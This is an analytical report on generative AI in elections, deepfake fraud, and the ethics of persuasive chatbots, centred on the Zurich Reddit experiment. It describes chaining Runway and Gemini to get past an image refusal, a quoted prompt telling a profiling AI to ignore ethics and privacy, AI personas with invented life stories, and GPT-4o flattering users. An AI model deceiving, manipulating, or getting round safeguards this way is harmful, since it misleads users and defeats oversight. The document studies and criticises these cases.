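The two results are compatible because one falsehood was old and the other was new. Journalists and officials have been rebutting claims about rigged voting machines for years, and chatbots have learned from those rebuttals. Hardly anyone had written about the accusation against Talarico when NewsGuard asked chatbots about it. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable information a data void. Whoever publishes first on such a subject can supply most of what a search finds. A chatbot that performs well on familiar conspiracy theories may therefore fail in the first hours of a new one, when a warning would be most useful.

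Some propagandists seem to create such voids on purpose. Lawfare describes the Pravda network as about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI models more than human readers. When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on claims the network had spread, they repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. The rate for ordinary questions is presumably much lower. In Talarico's case, the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Storm-1516 may simply have been lucky that chatbots picked up its video.

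The Brennan Center's results for images, audio and video were worse than those for text. Every tool it tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The researchers then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, and most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. They still failed after a California law began requiring companies to attach information about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools.

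Some of the refusals were also easy to get around. The researchers asked a tool from Runway, a video and image company, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded that picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, and it did. Each company's safeguard was weaker because another company's product was available.

When the researchers repeated their image requests in October, ChatGPT consistently responded with cartoons, which are much less likely to fool anyone. But Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's chatbot produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. The tests did not measure how many voters saw such images.

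### Impersonation for money

The effect of a successful fraud is easier to measure, because the victim sends money. In early 2024 Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company had joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and all the other colleagues were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million, or US$25 million. The company was the engineering firm Arup, which later confirmed the fraud.

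The employee at first suspected that the message about a secret transaction was a scam, but stopped suspecting it after the call. Seeing and hearing several colleagues used to be a good way to check such a message. The criminals faked this check, so the fraud is hard to blame on carelessness. Advice to "verify" would have helped only if it specified a method they couldn't fake, such as calling the finance director back on a known number.

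OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group based in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to support investment, romance and gambling schemes and to impersonate law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which scammers posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. They prompted ChatGPT by hand for some messages and used an automated chatbot for others.

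A romance scam can require weeks of affectionate conversation with each victim, and a chatbot can write much of it for many targets at once. The scam may be very profitable even if only one target in a thousand falls for it, whereas a political campaign that persuades so few people has probably wasted its money.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Much of the synthetic media in the American midterm elections came from the campaigns themselves and their supporters. The main count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. By May 2026 it had identified 33 advertisements made or altered with AI, which about $20 million had been spent on showing. The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports at least 164 such advertisements and just under $80 million in spending by early September. Its *GOP Lead in Senate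 Spending Narrows* (2026) puts spending at $137 million by 11 October.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that the money paid for 220 advertisements. Republican campaigns and groups ran 81% of the advertisements and did 88% of the spending. More than 70% of the advertisements carried no notice that they used AI. In 2024, the project tracking these advertisements had found less than $50,000 of such spending.

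After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported the higher total in its title, crediting Loreben Tuquero of the journalism institute Poynter. The increase since 2024 is very large, but AI advertisements still made up less than 3% of total spending on political advertising, which had passed $7 billion by late October according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

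The project's researchers call their count an underestimate. They found advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and looking for signs of AI in the advertisements they already tracked. These methods miss subtle uses. They also make advertisements with disclaimers easier to find, so the true share without one is probably higher than the project's figure. Federal law does not require a disclaimer. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), who help direct the project, blame the missing notices on a patchwork of state laws.

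The total also combines very different uses of AI. Some campaigns used it to replace stock footage of, say, a handshake, which deceives nobody about anything important. Others used it to show opponents saying things they never said. An advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican running against James Talarico, showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that, months earlier, a conservative nonprofit group had released several AI-generated advertisements that distorted his words and positions.

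Paxton's advertisement was less deceptive than the Russian video because it had a known sponsor and the crayon suggests that viewers weren't meant to take every detail literally. But it could still do harm. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, warns that voters may recognise an advertisement as AI-made and still be influenced by the misinformation in it. This agrees with the experiments on deepfake warnings, in which about half the people who knew that a confession was fake still relied on it. The spending figures don't show whether viewers of Paxton's advertisement came away with false beliefs about what Talarico had said.

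### Whether cheap fakes find an audience

Sceptics argue that none of this has changed many minds, and that it probably won't. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that fears about AI and elections go well beyond the evidence. False stories were plentiful before generative AI, and most people see few of them because they get their news from familiar sources. The people who consume the most misinformation tend to seek it out and often already agree with it. Changing anyone's vote is also difficult, even for well-funded campaigns. If so, making false stories cheaper to produce does little to help propagandists, because cost wasn't what limited them.

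The argument depends on whether publishing more articles attracts more readers. Suppose a site publishes ten articles a month, each read by 500 different people. With AI, it publishes 100. If each new article also attracts 500 new readers, the site's audience grows tenfold. If the same 5,000 people divide their attention among the 100 articles, each article averages 50 readers and the site's total audience stays the same.

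OpenAI's early investigations supported the sceptics. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of the operations it had found. According to LAist, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters at the time that AI helped operators write more and translate better, but didn't help them get the material to people in a credible way.

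A later case, "Stop News", illustrates his point. Its YouTube channel, which used an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. OpenAI at first rated the operation as more successful because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. Operators can therefore mislead investigators, as well as their own superiors, about their influence.

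The most developed reply to the sceptics is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. It concerns groups of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, remember earlier conversations and coordinate with one another. Such accounts could join an online community, adapt to what its members respond to, and gradually make a fringe opinion look like the common view. Propaganda would become cheaper to distribute as well as to produce, because a propagandist would no longer need many employees to build relationships with an audience.

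Swarms might also influence people by making a view seem widely held, rather than by arguing for it. People take some guidance from what others seem to think, which is usually sensible, since a view that many people have reached independently is more likely to be right. A thousand accounts controlled by one operator provide no such evidence, but a reader can't tell that they share an operator. Trials in which one chatbot openly argues with one person don't test this kind of influence, so the small lasting effects in those trials don't rule it out.

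The recent cases offer some evidence for each side. The Iranian operators' batches of comments most resembled a swarm, and almost nobody responded to them. But these seem to have been simple comments, not personas that spent months gaining a community's trust. The same operators did much better with articles that editors agreed to publish. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets, which a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. Better writing solved part of the operators' distribution problem, while in Talarico's case the chatbots distributed the claim for free.

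No large swarm has been publicly documented, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since a good one would be hard to detect. It doesn't support the warning either. Platforms could help settle this by estimating how much of what a community reads comes from coordinated accounts, and checking whether members' opinions change after those accounts arrive. For now, the sceptics seem right that fakes and propaganda have not been shown to swing an election. Their argument is weakest for fraud, which can succeed with only a few victims.

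### Surveys of suspicion and trust

Ridout fears that fakes will also lead voters to believe nothing, which would make it hard to vote on the basis of facts. Labarre and Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for signs of this in two surveys of American adults, with 1,003 and 1,059 respondents, during and after the 2024 presidential election. In both, the more often people said they saw campaign material they suspected was synthetic, the less confidence they had in the election results.

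This correlation could arise because seeing fakes makes people distrust elections, or because people who already distrust elections are quicker to suspect that what they see is fake. Something else could also cause both, such as spending a lot of time reading social media accounts that allege fraud. Each survey questioned people only once, so neither can show which came first.

The surveys also measured suspicion rather than exposure. In the detection experiments, people called about a third of real videos fake, and they presumably make similar mistakes about campaign videos. The Wesleyan Media Project found almost no spending on AI advertisements in 2024, so respondents who reported seeing a lot of synthetic material were probably thinking of unpaid posts and memes, or were sometimes wrong. If mistaken suspicion lowers confidence in elections, constant warnings about deepfakes could contribute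 to the loss of confidence they are meant to prevent.

Labarre and Christoffersen also asked what people would tolerate from candidates. People more familiar with technology were less tolerant of synthetic campaign material, while those who distrusted professional news media were more tolerant. Confidence in elections made no independent difference. The voters most willing to accept such material may therefore be among the hardest to reach with a newspaper's fact-check.

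To find out whether fakes reduce trust, researchers could survey the same people several times during a campaign and record what appears in their feeds. They could then see whether trust falls after people encounter fakes, and whether it falls just as much when people suspect real material of being fake.

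## Moral objections to treating minds as targets of optimisation

Some philosophers think it can be wrong to build an AI system to change people's beliefs, even if the system uses honest arguments. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024), call an act "pro tanto" wrong if it is wrong unless a stronger reason counts in its favour. For example, breaking a promise to a friend in order to drive a stranger to hospital is pro tanto wrong but still right. Most objections to optimising people's beliefs need to claim only that it is pro tanto wrong, so an operator can accept an objection and still argue that a good purpose outweighs it.

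Three cases show where the objections differ. In the first, which is hypothetical, a health charity trains a chatbot by rewarding it whenever a user's beliefs move towards what the medical evidence supports. The second is X's feed, which shifted some users' political opinions, apparently as a side effect of ranking posts by engagement. The third is a secret experiment on Reddit.

### The Zurich experiment

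On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion they accept may be flawed and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to see how often they would win deltas. In *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho (2025) reports that the team began with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 had received "shadow bans", which hide an account's posts from other users. The other 13 continued to post about 10 to 15 comments a day in total.

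Many of the comments included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one from a supposed male survivor of statutory rape, who said a 22-year-old woman targeted him when he was 15. Another account criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes other invented personas, including a former surrogate mother who opposed a ban on paid surrogacy, as well as doctors, lawyers and vets.

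For some comments, a second AI system first read the poster's history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the system's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

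The team's draft paper gave success rates of 18% for personalised comments and 17% for generic ones, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The profiling, among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, therefore seems to have added very little. According to The Decoder, the 1,783 comments won 137 deltas, a rate of less than 8%, so the team must have calculated the draft's rates on a smaller base, perhaps posts instead of comments.

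The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and said they had checked every comment by hand. Earlier studies had mostly paid people to take part in artificial settings. The researchers said that only an experiment on unsuspecting people could show how they would respond to a malicious operator. They also claimed that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to a journalist's report in the AI Incident Database. This is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's account of a bot that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

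The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university formally warned the principal investigator after the moderators complained, but also replied that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

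The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish their results and later issued a full apology. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left before the study began. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study by other researchers, analyses the identity claims and persuasive tactics in 1,532 of the experiment's comments.

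### Autonomy and the impossibility of neutrality

The argument from autonomy can be put in three steps:

1. People govern their own lives partly by forming beliefs from reasons they can weigh.
2. A system rewarded for changing beliefs will use whatever changes them, whether or not the person is weighing it.
3. Such a system therefore tends to weaken people's control over their own minds.

Susser and colleagues hold a version of this view. In *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, Cheong (2024) links this view to Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy as rational self-government, and adds that chatbots can influence people who are still making up their minds. Cheong cites an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about social media's effects on society, some with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's bias affected both what its users wrote and what they thought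 afterwards.

A defender of such optimisation can reply that nobody forms opinions free of influence. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, points out that most people can't think through most issues without relying on others. A feed or chatbot also has to put something first, so no arrangement is neutral, and even a chronological feed favours people who post often.

A feed has to arrange posts somehow, but as with nudges, that doesn't make every arrangement acceptable. A feed that shows people what they ask for still influences them, but one that tests posts to find those that change the most votes treats their opinions as something to adjust.

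The charity's chatbot could respect autonomy by explaining the medical evidence clearly. If it learned in training to frighten people instead, the objection would apply even though the resulting beliefs were true. The case against X's feed is weaker, because reading more posts from conservative activists may simply expose people to more conservative arguments. In the Zurich experiment, readers could weigh what the supposed rape survivor wrote but had no way of knowing it was fiction.

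### Using people merely as means

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that we must always treat people as ends, and never merely as means. The word "merely" permits ordinary exchanges such as buying bread, where the customer uses the baker but the baker knows this and agrees to it. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay it that he knows he can't keep. The lender can't agree to this, because the scheme works only if he doesn't know about it.

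The argument is that using people in a way they couldn't agree to treats them merely as means. It applies to an AI operator who secretly optimises for belief change, because the operator treats people's judgement as a number to raise, often by methods that would fail if people knew about them. The bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou made a related point about Zurich when she told Ho that informed consent "underpins respect for persons".

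One reply is that people do consent. The Zurich researchers described r/changemyview as an ethical setting because its members "ask for arguments against views they hold". This is a fairly good defence against the complaint that the researchers tried to change members' minds. But the forum bans undisclosed AI, so members had asked for arguments on the understanding that people would make them. They hadn't agreed to false life stories, profiling or taking part in research.

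Consent is also a weak defence for commercial chatbots. A user who mentions her debts agrees that the chatbot may use this information to help her. If it also uses the information to recommend a loan when she is most anxious, that use may still fall within the terms she accepted. Cheong argues that data protection law is hard to apply to such cases because the manipulation is so close to the use that people agreed to.

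Researchers can sometimes justify doing without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst gives the conditions she would check:

- The risks are no greater than those of daily life.
- No other method could answer the question.
- The knowledge is valuable enough to justify the waiver.
- The researchers tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data.
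- Whoever looks after the community has given permission.

Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably meant the Zurich experiment wasn't low-risk. The moderators said they would have refused permission. It is less clear whether another method would have worked. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, but that method can't measure how unsuspecting people react. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article proposed, as a compromise, asking members in advance whether they would accept deceptive studies in general. If they had agreed, the researchers could have studied them without telling them when an experiment was under way, and avoided much of the Kantian objection.

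The other two cases are easier to defend on this point. X's users know that an algorithm ranks the posts they see and can switch to the chronological feed, though they may not expect the ranking to affect their politics. The charity can announce what its chatbot is for and let people decide whether to use it.

### Indifference to truth

McKenna compares persuasive AI with the sophists of ancient Greece, who had a reputation for arguing any side for a fee. The comparison also draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of "bullshit", which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. It suggests the following objection:

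1. A persuader owes listeners some concern for whether the message is true.
2. Training that rewards only belief change strengthens whichever messages change beliefs most, true or false.
3. An operator who persuades people this way therefore wrongs them, even if a particular message happens to be true.

McKenna replies that people who care about the outcome of an argument aren't always more honest, since having something to gain often leads them to lie. McKenna also argues that if a chatbot gives someone good arguments about tax and she changes her mind after thinking about them, she has responded rationally, whether or not the chatbot cares about the outcome. McKenna accepts that listeners often have to take factual claims on trust, but sees no reason to think that AI is generally less reliable than people.

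That may be right about chatbots in general, but in the political trials, selecting open models' replies for persuasiveness made them slightly less accurate, and listeners hardly noticed inaccurate claims. McKenna's reply works best for arguments people can check for themselves.

The objection still applies to the charity's chatbot, because its reward depends on whether people reach true conclusions and not on whether the reasons it gives them are true. The chatbot would get the same reward for convincing a parent that a vaccine is safe with an invented trial as with a real one. The parent would be right about the vaccine, but might change their mind after learning that the trial was invented.

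DebunkBot, a real chatbot that Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested on people who believed conspiracy theories, had a similar gap in its instructions. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) quotes its prompt, which instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" people and to use simple language. The prompt didn't mention accuracy, although DebunkBot's claims may still have been true.

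Defenders can also point to good results, since a false belief about a vaccine can be fatal. But some people can react badly even when the average result improves. Wardle and colleagues found that some who resisted DebunkBot were furious, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". The researchers warn that such conversations may have reinforced some people's beliefs.

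X also ranks posts in its feed by predicted reactions, regardless of whether they are true. The Zurich team reviewed each comment for harm but approved life stories that it knew were false.

### One-sided power

McKenna worries mainly about the quantity of AI persuasion rather than its quality. Good public debate depends on what McKenna calls the marketplace of arguments, which should offer people a fair selection from every side. AI can produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes, and only a few companies can afford to build leading models. Those companies could therefore determine which arguments most people hear. This would be a problem even if they meant well, because everyone else would depend on their judgement.

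A common reply is that advertisers, preachers and politicians have always tried to change minds on a large scale. McKenna partly agrees, comparing AI with radio and television and rejecting the philosopher Luciano Floridi's warnings about "hypersuasion" as alarmist. McKenna doubts that AI will ever be vastly more persuasive than humans, because people are naturally wary of anyone trying to influence them. But McKenna still thinks AI makes a difference, because it removes most of the time and effort that producing arguments has always taken.

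Chatbot persuasion also differs from advertising in how easily outsiders can challenge it. Everyone who watches a television advertisement sees the same thing, so a competitor or journalist can point out what is wrong with it. Chatbot conversations differ for each user, and outsiders rarely see them. Cheong adds that people tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a friend or therapist, while even developers can't fully explain why a model gave a particular reply.

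McKenna's premise about cost is less secure. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with a model small enough to run on a laptop suggest that campaigns and fraudsters can build persuasive models cheaply. If so, a few companies are less likely to dominate the supply of arguments. This is hardly reassuring, and control over what people see is still concentrated, since X's owner can change what millions of people read without producing any arguments.

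The Zurich team had more information than the people it replied to, though it was far from dominating their forum, which received about 7,000 posts a day. When the team personalised a comment, its AI had a profile of the poster, who knew only the commenter's invented biography.

### Shared trust and public debate

After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether r/changemyview could serve its purpose if members stopped trusting that they were talking to people. Her question points to the argument that people can deliberate together only if they can usually assume one another to be sincere. Covert AI personas give them a reason to doubt that sincerity. Each persona therefore damages the trust that the whole community relies on, including members who never read its comments.

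Fake personas also give readers false evidence about what members of a group think. When a Black man explains why he opposes Black Lives Matter, readers learn something about the range of opinion among Black people. The same comment from an invented man provides no such evidence, though it appears to. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, includes the groups that the AI impersonated among those the experiment wronged.

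One reply is that this trust was already misplaced, because anyone could have been using a chatbot on the forum. If so, the researchers exposed the danger rather than creating it. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated, agreed that they were right about the danger and thought they meant well. But the Zurich team, unlike people a bank hires to test its security, tested a community that hadn't asked for it. The team's fake testimony misled people who were trying to have a real discussion.

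McKenna also considers a slower harm, drawing on John Stuart Mill's view that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. If everyone relied on AI summaries, eventually nobody might be able to explain why their society believes what it does. McKenna finds this somewhat alarmist, because it isn't clear why having summaries would make everyone stop reading and arguing.

Users of X can't easily tell whether a view looks popular in their feed because many people hold it or because it gets strong reactions, even though the feed doesn't invent people. The charity's chatbot wouldn't damage trust in this way if it were open about its purpose and honest about its evidence.

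### Freedom of thought and cognitive liberty

International human rights law protects freedom of thought as well as freedom of speech. The Nathanson Centre's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human* reports the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz's account of the origins of the right to freedom of thought after the Second World War. Its drafters had seen what mass propaganda could do, and they understood the right as absolute, so that states could not balance it against other interests.

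In 2014 Bublitz and Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from mental manipulation. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) describe the analogy with the right to bodily integrity. A doctor needs a patient's consent before operating, and on this view certain kinds of interference with someone's mind should also require consent. Nita Farahany, a law professor, defends a broader right to "cognitive liberty", meaning self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. If people have such a right, the operator of a system that changes their beliefs by hidden manipulation without their consent violates it.

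It is difficult to decide which influences a right to freedom of thought should forbid, since a right against every unrequested influence would forbid sermons and election posters. *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* describes the right as usually understood to mean that nobody may impermissibly alter people's thoughts, force people to reveal them, or punish people for them. It argues that the right isn't completely absolute and shouldn't be. Even an absolute ban on "impermissible" alteration would not settle which alterations are impermissible. In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues describe the right's content and scope as still under debate.

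Keese and Leiser (2025) propose a four-factor test in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*. The test gives mixed results when applied to the three cases.

| Factor | Charity's chatbot | X's feed | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Low, if the charity states its aim | Partial, since users know that X ranks posts but not what this does to their opinions | High |
| Targeting of vulnerabilities | Only if training teaches it to | Unclear, though it does exploit anger | Unclear, since it targeted personal traits that needn't be weaknesses |
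| Importance of the thoughts affected | High | High | Often high |
| Frequency and duration | Usually low | High for regular users | Usually low |

The Zurich experiment was the most deceptive of the three, but it may not be the clearest violation of freedom of thought, because most posters probably read only a comment or two. X's feed is less deceptive but influences people far more often.

The right also offers limited protection from companies. Cheong notes that the free speech guarantee in the United States Constitution, which courts have linked to freedom of thought, restrains governments, not private firms. Companies can also use the guarantee in their own defence. In 2014 a federal court in New York held that it protected the search engine Baidu's choice of results, despite allegations that Baidu suppressed material about China's democracy movement. A developer might use the same defence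 against a law on manipulative chatbots. The right applies more easily when a state controls a chatbot's answers, as when China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

### Whether only outcomes matter

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can reject several of these objections together. If a covert chatbot leaves someone with truer beliefs and does no harm, they see nothing wrong with it. The University of Zurich reasoned similarly when it weighed minimal risks against important insights.

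Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that deceiving people without their consent is not low-risk, and that members' reactions showed the deception had caused harm. Consequentialists can make this reply too, and may well condemn the experiment once they count distress and lost trust among its results.

Consequentialists and Kantians disagree about deception that nobody discovers. Suppose a charity's chatbot tells a worried parent about an invented trial, the parent has the child vaccinated, and the lie never comes to light. If the lie has no other effects, a consequentialist has to approve of it. A Kantian would say that the charity has wronged the parent, who made an important decision on false evidence. In practice, the two may still agree on policy, because a charity that measures only how much its chatbot changes people's beliefs can't tell which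 of the chatbot's lies will do no harm.

### Responsibility when nobody intended the influence

The Zurich researchers meant to change people's minds. OpenAI didn't mean GPT-4o to flatter its users, and there is no good evidence that X designed its feed to make people more conservative. The usual legal concept for unintended harm is negligence, roughly the failure to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm.

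Before 2024, a company might reasonably have failed to foresee that rewarding its model for a thumbs-up would teach it to exploit a small group of vulnerable users. That excuse is much weaker now that Williams and colleagues' experiments and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update have shown the risks of training on such feedback.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

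B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and there is a 10% chance that an update will make it flatter them. If it does, one user in 10,000 will make a bad decision that costs $500. The loss would then be $5 million and the expected loss $500,000, so it would be negligent to skip a $100,000 test that would catch the problem. Harm that is rare among users can therefore justify a good deal of testing when a system has so many of them. The formula is much less useful for political opinions, since nobody can put an agreed price on a changed view of Zelensky.

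Cheong divides a chatbot's development and use into four stages. People create the data, developers train the model, other companies may adapt it, and users talk to it. Influence can arise at any stage, often without anyone intending it, so Cheong defines AI manipulation without reference to intent.

But the many contributors need not be equally responsible. It seems fair to assign the most responsibility to those who could foresee and prevent the influence. Developers choose the training rewards and can test the model before release. An operator is responsible for what it adds, such as the bank's decision to reward only sales. Someone whose old forum posts ended up in the training data could neither foresee nor prevent the result. Users have little responsibility for being influenced in ways they can't see, but somewhat more if they ask for flattery and ignore warnings about it.

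Even when a company has clearly been careless, a victim may be unable to prove that its AI system changed her mind. Researchers can compare a group of users with a control group, but one person can't know what she would have believed without the system. The European Commission once proposed a directive that would have eased this problem by presuming causation in some cases where a company had failed in its duties. The EU's Digital Services Act bans platform designs that deceive or manipulate users, but Cheong finds it unclear whether the ban covers chatbots.

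It can be unclear who is responsible for influencing people's beliefs, even when the influence is intentional. The Zurich researchers defended themselves by saying that the ethics committee had approved their approach, while the university said that the committee only gave advice and that the researchers were responsible.

### Conditions for acceptable persuasion

Critics of persuasive AI don't necessarily want to ban it, and Cheong considers it unrealistic to eliminate AI manipulation. The objections suggest conditions under which a persuasive system could be acceptable.

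| Condition | Objection it addresses | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The operator discloses that the system is an AI, what it is meant to persuade people of, and who is paying | Using people merely as means; damage to trust | People may still believe false claims |
| People can contest what the system tells them | Autonomy; one-sided power | Many won't have the time or knowledge |
| Developers never reward belief shift alone | Indifference to truth | Somebody has to judge accuracy |
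| The system doesn't target vulnerabilities or keep pressing people | Freedom of thought | Vulnerabilities can be hard to identify |
| An independent body reviews the system before people use it | Doubtful consent; unclear responsibility | The body needs the power to refuse |

Disclosure makes consent possible, and it also affects how people judge arguments. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people are more critical when they know or suspect that AI is involved. But disclosure isn't enough by itself, since voters in the election trials knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them and many still changed their views.

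The chance to contest an argument matters because changing someone's mind isn't the same as making a good case. Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, distinguishes persuasion, a psychological effect, from persuasiveness, a quality an argument gains by withstanding opposition. Measuring belief shift captures only persuasion. An operator could get closer to persuasiveness by linking claims to their sources and letting another chatbot argue the opposite side.

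The charity could likewise reward its chatbot for accurate claims, penalise it for omitting important evidence, and check whether users can explain both sides afterwards. The chatbot would probably persuade fewer people, and the charity would have to accept that some will understand the evidence and still disagree.

Cheong proposes outside review boards modelled on those that approve university research, along with professional ethics rules for developers. Wardle and colleagues want an independent advisory board to consider whether researchers should try to persuade people on a given topic at all. The Zurich case suggests that such bodies need more than an advisory role, because the researchers broke the forum's rules even though the ethics committee had told them not to.

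McKenna doubts that any set of conditions would end the political conflict over persuasive AI, because people will disagree about whether a particular system meets them. A parent who thinks a new vaccine is dangerous won't accept a health agency's assurance that its chatbot tells the truth. Disclosure and the chance to contest a system's claims are easier to agree on, since the same parent can still support a rule that makes the chatbot identify its sponsor and respond to objections.
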